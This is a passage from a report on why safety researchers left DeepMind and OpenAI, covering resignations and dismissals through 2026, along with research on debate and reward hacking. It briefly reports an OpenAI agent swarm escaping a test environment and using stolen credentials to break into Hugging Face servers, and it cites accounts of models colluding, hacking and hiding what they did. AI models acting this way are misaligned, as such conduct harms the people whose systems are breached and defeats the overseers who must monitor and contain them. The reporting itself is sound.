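Leike, first author on the Gridworlds paper, was the most prominent early departure. He had spent at least three and a half years at DeepMind when he moved to OpenAI in January 2021. There he got his own team, at a company that was applying the preference research to language models. Those advantages could explain the move without any quarrel at DeepMind, although this explanation is inferred from what he did next.

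Richard Ngo, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team, also left and later worked on governance at OpenAI. Ortega, who also co-wrote the Gridworlds paper, was still writing with Everitt and Legg in the 2021 incentives paper, but that doesn't establish how long he stayed. In the early 2020s OpenAI was drawing people from DeepMind, including Leike and Ngo, even as its own first safety team broke up.

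Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind before leaving the industry. He co-wrote the September 2019 fine-tuning paper at OpenAI and was leading a team at DeepMind by 2022, so he spent between about one and four years at DeepMind. He left for the UK AI Security Institute in December 2023 and, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*, started there in April 2024 after a break for travel and some mathematics.

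His reasons had little to do with DeepMind in particular. He thought that technical safety research was moving too slowly, that too few people were working on coordination between AI developers and the rest of society, and that governments had a large role in that coordination. He also believed that people could avoid risky actions much more easily if they had plenty of safe and beneficial alternatives, and that the institute could help provide them. He now criticises safety teams at AI companies in general, though, saying that culture, groupthink and the advantages of working inside a company lead them to pursue a narrow range of strategies.

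DeepMind lost a senior member of staff when Irving left for the institute. ASAT has since collaborated with the institute on the practical problems of monitoring AI systems that might try to evade control, so DeepMind kept some contact with the work he joined.

### Research that outlasted its leader

Irving's departure is also a test of whether DeepMind's research depended on its leader. One of his team's main ideas in 2022 was debate between AI systems in front of a human judge. If the programme had depended on him alone, it should have faded after December 2023.

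In July 2026 ASAT was still working on supervising stronger systems, and most of that effort was going into debate experiments. The team had not yet published most of these experiments, so their quality is hard to judge from outside. It had published theoretical work on obfuscated arguments, a known weakness of debate.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If it has to challenge one step and picks at random, it will choose a sound one 99 times in 100, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

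A newer version, prover-estimator debate, lets the opponent attach a probability to each step. It might give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%*

The dishonest debater must now point to a step whose probability is too low. It can't do so convincingly, because it built the argument so that nobody could tell the good steps from the bad one. The honest debater no longer has to find the flaw itself. The example is simplified, but it shows why the change helps. DeepMind made this progress after the head of its debate work had left.

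The early concern with badly written goals also survived. A method called MONA trains an agent to consider only the immediate step, which an overseer approves or rejects based on its likely long-term value. The agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn reward many steps later, even if the overseer would never have spotted it. It can still carry out long plans if the overseer recognizes their value. The boat that circled for points in 2016 was an early example of the broader problem that MONA addresses.

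Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, had less continuity. In August 2024 the team was concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that researchers hope people can understand individually. It had made a large investment in training them for every layer of two of Google's open models. The team then tried using them for practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Neel Nanda, the team's lead in 2026, has publicly supported the change.

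Keeping the same people would not have kept the research programme the same, because dropping a method that fails is good research practice. Staff retention and research continuity therefore need separate evidence. DeepMind continued to work on debate after Irving left, and it stopped treating sparse autoencoders as central for reasons unrelated to anyone's resignation.

### The resignations of 2026

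Before 2026, safety researchers who left DeepMind mostly did so without public protest. Then, within about two months, three current or former safety staff publicly explained their departures.

Alex Turner was the first to leave. He had worked at DeepMind since at least March 2024 and was known for helping to invent activation steering, a way of changing a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Kanchwala reported in July that Turner had quit over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which Turner said lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by AI. He had spent months pressing for stronger restrictions. About 600 Google employees had also opposed classified AI work.

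By his own account, the contract was slightly less decisive than the headlines suggested. He began to think about leaving in February, when he concluded that Google would probably sign it, and wondered whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. The signing clearly ended his time at DeepMind, since he was unable to work after it. He thought he would have stayed a few more months without the contract, but he might have left before long anyway. When he explained his decision, he had no new job and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

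Turner connected the contract with his research as well as his ethics. He expected the military to run Google's models in isolated data centres, where nobody trained to detect deception would be reading the models' reasoning. He thought this would remove one of the main protections against a dangerous model. But he described his decision mainly as a response to Google's failure to keep its ethical commitments.

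After a doctorate in interpretability, Josh Engels worked on ASAT, where he studied how the later stages of training affect models and stress-tested alignment methods. *Pesquisador da DeepMind deixa equipe de segurança e alerta para riscos* (Fraga, 2026) reported the announcement of his departure on 13 September. Engels said he had left three weeks earlier, in late August. He had joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

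According to Kanchwala, Engels had liked working at DeepMind and had turned down jobs at its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, because nobody yet knows how to make systems safe enough for it. He pointed to reports of models colluding, hacking companies and hiding what they had done. No single incident seemed especially dangerous to him, but together they persuaded him that current models were not aligned well enough to begin recursive self-improvement. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) led with his warning of harm within five years.

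At METR, he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing protections work, which is close to what he was already doing at DeepMind. The move freed him to judge the whole industry's progress from outside.

Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, announced his resignation within days of Engels's post. He was "extremely concerned" about where the technology was heading and thought that humanity might be running out of time to prevent a catastrophe. He wanted companies to slow their race, disclose more and agree on a pace that society could safely absorb. His next job would be helping more people work on catastrophic risk. Both announcements came shortly after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic.

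People outside the safety team also left Google that year over its military work. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android who did not work at DeepMind, resigned over the Pentagon contract. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. She had stopped working the day after the company announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday.

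Counting Liguori as a safety researcher would inflate the team's losses. Her case helps explain Turner's, though, because it shows that people whose work had nothing to do with alignment also left over the contract. Turner's resignation is evidence about Google as an employer, while Engels's and Chughtai's are mainly evidence of how dangerous safety researchers believed AI development had become at any company.

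### How much the exits matter

Three public resignations are a small loss for a team of this size. SignalFire's figures imply that DeepMind loses about 12% of its staff a year, and at that rate a team of 30 to 50 would ordinarily lose about four to six people. ASAT gave that size range in 2024 and may have grown since. Three is only a minimum, however, because people who leave quietly rarely appear in the news.

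None of the three was a team leader. Turner was an established researcher, while Engels had come from a doctorate. Chughtai began working in the field only in early 2022, so he spent at most about four and a half years at DeepMind. Legg, Shah and Nanda were still there in July, and Krakovna was there in November, after Turner, Engels and Chughtai had left. DeepMind lost their skill and some unfinished work, but much less institutional memory than it would have lost if Shah or Krakovna had left.

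DeepMind's model-building side lost more senior people that summer. Nolan reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, had gone to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company with three other prominent researchers. Hassabis also gave up the daily running of DeepMind in August. By comparison, the safety team's known leadership looks fairly stable.

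It is debatable whether the resignations amount to a collective exit. Engels and Chughtai left close together and for similar reasons, but they went to different jobs, and there were only two of them. Turner had a separate grievance. DeepMind had seen no departure like that of Amodei and his colleagues, who left OpenAI to build a rival company together.

The reasons for leaving changed, which makes the break with the past harder to dismiss. Irving had left to do government work he thought useful, and Leike had left for another AI company. In 2026 DeepMind's safety researchers were leaving because of what Google had agreed to do, or because they thought the whole industry was moving too fast, even though their senior colleagues had long served quietly.

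Some of those who left and some of those who stayed feared the pace of AI development. As Google employees, Krakovna and Shah signed the July 2026 statement about slowing advanced AI, which made a case similar to the one Chughtai made two months later.

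## Who left OpenAI's safety staff, and when

OpenAI's safety researchers have mostly left in clusters. A group around Dario Amodei left over the winter of 2020–2021. Between February and August 2024, at least 14 more people who had worked on AGI safety resigned or lost their jobs. Within three months in 2026, the company lost its head of safety systems, dismissed three researchers and lost the man who had led the writing of its safety reports. Heavy hiring between these periods replenished the safety staff.

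### The group that founded Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. He was vice president of research and had spent nearly five years at the company. He helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and set the direction of research with Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which they had told the company would probably involve less product development and more research. OpenAI gave no other explanation.

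Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to years of collaboration, and Amodei had told a staff meeting earlier that month that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. An announcement like this is good evidence of dates and job titles, but few people would mention a disagreement in one.

The "handful" was about ten people. Users of the forum LessWrong compiled a list in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a thread about the announcement, using Twitter posts, LinkedIn profiles and reports from other users. Including Christiano, who left at about the same time, the total is twelve.

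| Person | Main work at OpenAI | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of research, co-author of the human-preference papers | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Human-preference research, then GPT-3 | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research | January 2021 | Alignment Research Center |
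| Daniela Amodei | Management of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Policy | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Policy research | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan, Ben Mann and Sam McCandlish | Building and studying large language models | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Unclear | January 2021 | Anthropic |
| Jacob Jackson | Unclear | Winter 2020–2021 | A project of his own |

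Only the top four had clearly done technical safety research, and two of those, Dario Amodei and Brown, had recently put much of their effort into GPT-3. Clark had co-written the 2016 account of the circling boat, but he worked on policy. Many of the others cared about the risks of AI, which is partly why they followed Amodei, but most of them would not have counted as technical safety staff.

Ten of the twelve founded a new company together, the clearest case of a collective exit at either laboratory. Those who left formed a working team that included the research head, several engineers who knew how to train the largest models, and the managers who could run a company.

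Christiano, who had joined in 2017, left separately but within weeks, at the end of January 2021. After a few months of planning and time off, he was working full time on the Alignment Research Center, which TIME describes as a nonprofit in Berkeley that does theoretical alignment research and develops tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both later began consulting it before releasing models.

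He returned to OpenAI some time after its October 2025 restructuring, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board. He also sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He still counts as a departure in retention figures because he is not an employee.

### How much of the safety team left in 2021

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) has eight authors. Of the four already counted as having left OpenAI, only Amodei and Brown went to Anthropic. This is one check on the claim, often made in the field, that nearly all of OpenAI's safety team left for Anthropic.

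Jeff Wu stayed until 2024, and Alec Radford was still at OpenAI in May 2024. Nisan Stiennon's and Daniel Ziegler's departure dates are uncertain, but even if both had left for Anthropic that winter, Anthropic would have taken only four of the eight.

Ryan Lowe, Schulman and Miles Brundage all stayed at OpenAI until 2024. Lowe was working on language models and human preferences by 2020, Schulman later ran the alignment research, and Brundage worked on policy.

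The claim is more accurate for leaders. Amodei, Christiano and Olah had each led a line of safety research, and all three had left by February 2021, though several of the researchers who worked on the problems they chose stayed. When one user in the LessWrong thread wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI, another replied that Leike had just joined and would lead the alignment team.

When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, it also said it was reorganising to bring research, product and safety closer together. It put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, and Altman described making AI safer as a key part of her new role.

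### Hiring between the waves

The safety staff grew after Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021. Johannes Heidecke joined that year as a safety analyst. By May 2024, the researcher Carroll Wainwright had worked with Leike for two and a half years, which means they started working together in late 2021. Kokotajlo joined in 2022 to work on governance, and David Robinson joined in about early 2023. Jonathan Uesato, who had co-written DeepMind's account of specification gaming in 2020, also moved to OpenAI.

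By late 2023 the Superalignment team had about 20 people. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people across the company were working on AGI safety. OpenAI had hired several times as many technical safety researchers as it lost in 2021, so headcount alone would not show that loss.

Unlike the old staff, most of the new staff had come to work under Leike or on a programme that he and Sutskever ran, a difference that mattered later. Few had a long history with the company apart from those two.

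### The end of the Superalignment team

The second wave began before its best-known resignations and lasted most of 2024.

| When in 2024 | Who left | How |
|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders, Superalignment | Resigned |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, reasoning and previously safety | Dismissed over alleged leaks |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance | Resigned |
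| May | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, heads of Superalignment | Resigned |
| By late August | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeff Wu | Left on various dates |
| August | John Schulman, head of alignment research | Left for Anthropic |
| October | Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness | Resigned |

Saunders gave no reason when he resigned. Kokotajlo did: he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI.

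The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* summarised a report in The Information that the dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov followed an internal power struggle, and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper and spent some time on the safety team, but he was working on reasoning when OpenAI dismissed him, so counting him as safety staff is a judgement call.

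On 14 May Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost a decade, and Leike followed within hours. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Sutskever said he was leaving to pursue a project that meant a lot to him personally. He also said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned. Days later he explained that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence.

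OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month. It had announced the team ten months earlier, with a four-year goal and a pledge of a fifth of its computing power. Some of the remaining members moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

In late May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to recommend decisions on safety and security for its projects. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team, led by Altman, with the same task as the old one. That overstates the similarity, because the committee employed no researchers to work out how to align a superhuman system.

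More people left over the summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Burns, Kirchner and Wu among those who had gone by 26 August. All three had co-written the weak-to-strong paper, and Burns was its first author. Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever had also left, so at least seven of the paper's twelve authors were gone within nine months of publication. Retention was therefore at most 42% (5 of 12), compared with a maximum of 67% when only four departures were certain.

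DeepMind had kept at least seven of the eleven debate authors (64%) after nine months. The ranges in this comparison no longer overlap, so DeepMind kept a larger share whatever happened to the authors whose status is still unknown. If all of those authors stayed, Fisher's test now gives a p-value of about 0.5%, down from 9%, though it still assumes that each author decided independently whether to leave.

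Schulman left in the same month as Goldman's article, so OpenAI's alignment research lost two leaders in three months. He went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment but didn't stay long. He later moved to Thinking Machines, another AI start-up, according to a note added to the title of the LessWrong thread *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. Only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained after he left.

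Unlike the staff who left in 2021, most of those who left in 2024 had no shared plan. They came from the same workplace, which had stopped functioning. The two heads of a team resigned on the same day, the company closed the team, and its researchers left one by one over the next three months. Several joined Anthropic, which was an established employer by then, but nobody was recruiting them as a group for a new company.

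### Kokotajlo's estimate

The figure most often attached to this period comes from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman that of about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety, only about 16 were left:

*(30 − 16) ÷ 30 ≈ 47%*

Goldman's headline described this as "nearly half". Kokotajlo gave two rounded headcounts and no list of names. He had left in April, so he must have relied on others for what happened over the summer. He still had friends doing AGI safety work at the company.

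Rounding alone makes the share who left uncertain. If there were actually 27 to 33 staff at the start and 14 to 18 remained, between 33% and 58% left.

The names of those who left help to check Kokotajlo's estimate that the staff fell from about 30 to about 16. Goldman listed ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Adding Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo himself gives 14, the same as the estimated drop. The match is less precise than it looks, because both figures are rounded and the count depends on whom one includes. Adding Lowe would make it 15, while Kokotajlo could be excluded because he worked on governance, and Sutskever because he was chief scientist of the whole company. Still, the names make it hard to argue that Kokotajlo greatly exaggerated how many had left. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check, because nobody has published the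 names of those who stayed.

Even the low end of the range is far above ordinary attrition. At SignalFire's company-wide rate for OpenAI, a safety staff of 30 would have lost about 12%, or four people, over eight months.

OpenAI replied the day after the article appeared. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and welcomed rigorous debate. In the statement, OpenAI gave no figures and did not dispute Kokotajlo's.

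Kokotajlo's estimate became broader as other people repeated it. Two months later, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Kokotajlo had counted only people working on AGI safety, not those OpenAI employed to make its current models safe.

He also thought that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Their reasons overlapped, and a company can lose half a team this way without anyone planning a joint exit.

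### AGI Readiness and the other teams

Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years, longer than almost anyone else in the safety and policy groups. He wanted to work on AI policy with fewer constraints on what he could publish. He led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how the company and the world should prepare for AGI. OpenAI disbanded it and moved its members to other teams, with the economists joining the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

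His exit was much less hostile than Leike's. Altman had commented on drafts of his resignation post. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his next project, but he had not decided whether to accept because doing so might compromise his independence. He also encouraged people to keep taking jobs at the company, provided they took their influence on its culture seriously.

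A narrow count of technical staff would exclude Brundage, who was a policy researcher, and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law and had left for the Institute for Law & AI earlier in the year.

Other safety teams changed leaders without losing them to a rival. One was the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the company removed the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024 and moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations, but later stepped down. Mądry stayed at OpenAI, but his move meant that Preparedness, Superalignment and AGI Readiness all lost their leaders in the same year.

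Also in 2024, Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems. By the end of that year, hardly any of OpenAI's safety groups had the same leader as at the start.

Later departures are harder to date. In April 2025 a group of former employees signed a public letter opposing OpenAI's plans to restructure as a for-profit company. Fortune listed Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Lowe and Stiennon among them. A signature shows only that somebody had left by then, and some of the signatories had probably been gone for years. The letter does confirm that Stiennon, from the fine-tuning group, has left. Wu has left too, so at least six of that group's eight authors are gone.

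Andrea Vallone also left, in late 2025. She had led safety research on mental health, which falls outside this report's definition of technical safety because it concerns how present-day chatbots treat their users.

### Safety and research merge in 2026

OpenAI made two more changes to its safety organisation before the October dismissals. It first disbanded the mission alignment team in February. The team had only a loose connection to Superalignment, since Schulman had inherited the alignment research, though Gizmodo described the team as an apparent successor. Achiam, the team's leader, became "chief futurist" and then resigned in early July.

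Heidecke's departure became public days after Achiam's. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one.

Heidecke had been at OpenAI for about five years, a long time for a member of its safety staff. He arrived soon after the Anthropic group left and stayed through the departures of 2024. His work included model alignment and the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, so he was closer to the technical research than Brundage or Achiam.

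Stan called the reorganisation the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. OpenAI had also promised closer integration of research, product and safety in December 2020, on the day it announced Amodei's exit. In 2026 Chen explained the change by saying that safety work had become harder to coordinate because the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. Gizmodo's writer suspected that a reorganisation might also make it easier to trim safety procedures, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence.

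### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three were more recent hires than the people who left in 2024. In July 2025 Korbak was still at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, so neither can have been at OpenAI for much more than a year.

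Their jobs matter to the dispute. In July OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Engels would soon leave DeepMind to join, to investigate independently. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

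OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not say what the violations were or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers each described something different:

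- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. After a meeting with the head of safety, a security guard took his badge and walked him out.
- Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, it had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so.
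- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Chan reported.

On 8 October the three published a four-page joint letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the letter's recipients as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The three denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article in September on how hard the model might be to monitor. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors,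 and warned that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Korbak and OpenAI could both be describing the same exchanges with METR. If so, they disagree about whether those exchanges broke the rules, and settling that would require knowing what he shared and what his instructions were. Wang's account fits Balesni's explanation least well, because the accusation she describes concerns an executive's email and has no obvious connection with safety research. She plainly suspects the accusation was a pretext, and it may have been, but she offered no direct proof of the company's motives.

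OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly mishandling confidential information. That brings the total to five safety researchers dismissed over such accusations in two and a half years. There are no dismissals of this kind among the known departures of DeepMind's technical safety staff.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the first report of the dismissals. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI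 safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Robinson objected specifically to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He thought that this approach was bound to produce occasional failures, and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch had reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. An essay for a national magazine usually takes more than two days to write and edit, so he had probably decided to leave before the dismissals became public.

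The 2026 departures have no single cause or destination. Achiam and Heidecke left around the time of a reorganisation, the company removed three people against their will, and Robinson resigned in protest. Nobody has reported that any of them planned to start a company together, and no team collapsed after they left the way Superalignment did. The departures resemble DeepMind's losses of the same summer more than OpenAI's earlier waves, except that DeepMind's researchers all chose to go.

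Robinson wrote in his essay that, after three and a half years, he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. At SignalFire's rate, about half of the people hired alongside him would still have been there. His seniority was due more to the company's growth than to departures. OpenAI had hired so many people since 2023 that someone who joined after ChatGPT's release could have been there longer than most of the staff.

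## Corporate structure as an explanation

DeepMind's safety researchers have worked for a subsidiary of one of the world's richest companies. OpenAI's have worked for an organisation that had to keep finding new money. One explanation for the gap in retention starts from that difference and has four steps:

1. A laboratory whose rich parent covers its costs does not need to sell products to survive.
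2. A laboratory that must keep raising capital comes under pressure to sell products.
3. That pressure drives safety researchers out.
4. The subsidiary therefore keeps its safety researchers for longer.

The conclusion also assumes that the parent company leaves the laboratory alone. Google could afford to let DeepMind do research without selling anything, but it could also demand products at any time.

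An explanation based on corporate structure also has to distinguish who pays for the research from who has the legal power to decide what happens to it. DeepMind had secure funding but little legal power over its own future, while OpenAI's nonprofit board had a great deal of legal power but too little money.

### Google's money

In 2019 DeepMind lost £476.6 million on revenue of £265.5 million. Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to it that year and agreed to keep funding it, as Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*. If DeepMind's costs were roughly its revenue plus its loss, revenue covered just over a third of them:

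*265.5 ÷ (265.5 + 476.6) ≈ 36%*

Even this revenue came from Alphabet. DeepMind sold nothing directly to consumers and dealt mainly with Google, YouTube and other Alphabet businesses, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. DeepMind made that profit in 2020, when its turnover more than tripled to £826.2 million, but the profit mostly reflected payments from other Alphabet companies. DeepMind's 2024 accounts still describe its business as research and development services for the rest of the group.

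DeepMind lost about $650 million in 2019, roughly 2% of Alphabet's $34 billion profit that year. Google could cover losses of that size for a long time, so DeepMind needed no outside customers or investors.

This shelter depended on the research costing little compared with what the parent earned. By 2026 Google had pledged to spend up to $205 billion in a single year on capital projects to support its AI ambitions, which put pressure on Kavukcuoglu to show results quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The money pays for much more than DeepMind, but a parent spending that much has strong reasons to interfere. When Jeff Dean left Google that August, he said that working outside a public company would let his new team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest, Nolan reported.

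### The terms of the 2014 sale

DeepMind's founders did not want to rely on Google's goodwill. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that the sale agreement ruled out military or intelligence use of any DeepMind technology. TIME describes a similar promise covering military and surveillance uses.

The founders also wanted to settle who would control AGI. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's profile for The Economist's magazine 1843, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. According to 9to5Google's summary of the profile, the agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might create.

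These terms come from interviews and unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how firmly the wording bound Google. In practice, the safeguards were weak. The independent ethics board that DeepMind's leaders had hoped for met only once, according to TIME, and Google soon replaced it with its company-wide AI Principles. The principles allowed Google to develop technology that might cause harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and they did not rule out sales to armed forces.

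Google's cloud business later sold packages that included DeepMind's technology to governments, including Israel's Ministry of Defence. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them out. Google replied that it followed its AI Principles and that its Israeli contract did not cover weapons or intelligence work. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Three months after the letter, four people told TIME that Google had done none of what the signatories asked.

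The military promise had weakened well before the events of 2026. DeepMind's safety researchers stayed through those years anyway, which suggests that the promise was not what kept most of them there.

### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders also spent years trying to regain some legal independence. The talks failed in 2021, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which cites reporting by the Wall Street Journal. One idea was to adopt a legal structure like those nonprofits use, close to what OpenAI already had, because the founders thought that no single company should control very powerful AI.

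Hassabis later defended a less formal approach in *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography written with unusual access to him and his company. He said he had at first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, which would hold even if the two sides stopped trusting each other. He decided instead to build real trust with Google's leaders so that he would be included when safety questions came up. Turner, who quotes these remarks, thinks Hassabis's inclusion achieved very little.

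Including a laboratory's leader in company decisions protects the laboratory only while that leader has influence and chooses to use it. A legal structure could have outlasted Hassabis's time as chief executive. But the failure of the talks on legal independence did not set off any known wave of resignations from the safety team. Leike had already gone to OpenAI that January, months before the news came out, and Krakovna, Everitt, Legg and Shah all stayed. DeepMind never had legal independence, so that can't explain its early retention.

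Two years later, DeepMind also became less separate from Google in practice. OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google, and in April 2023 the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up its work. In his announcement, *Google Deepmind*, Pichai put Hassabis in charge of building AI for the company's next generation of products. Alphabet also stopped reporting DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", the category for its more speculative businesses, and moved them into its corporate costs, according to Fortune (2023).

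DeepMind's 2024 accounts describe the merger as an "internal alignment of priorities" with no effect on the company's operations. But PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* cited a June 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek report, based on interviews with about two dozen Google employees, that the merger had left staff frustrated. The Straits Times reported that researchers from the two laboratories were still working on separate continents, which slowed decisions. Distance from California may have given the London staff some independence, though no contract guaranteed it.

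### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI, by contrast, started out short of money. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but OpenAI says the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. DeepMind lost about five times that amount in 2019 alone.

In March 2019 OpenAI created what it called a capped-profit company, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100:

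*$10 million invested → at most $1 billion returned*

The cap limited how much investors could earn if OpenAI became enormously successful. It did little to reduce commercial pressure before the cap was reached, since until then investors wanted growth as much as any others would.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company and owed its duty to the mission. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit.

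OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft had the opposite effect. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and a reported $10 billion more in early 2023. It also supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models, and sold those models to its own customers. Within a year of the first investment, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3. However, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

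Both companies had written special rules for AGI. At DeepMind, an ethics board would control it, and at OpenAI, the nonprofit would withhold it from Microsoft. Neither rule covered the decisions that safety researchers later resigned over, such as how much computing power their team received, how quickly to release a product, or whether to sign a military contract.

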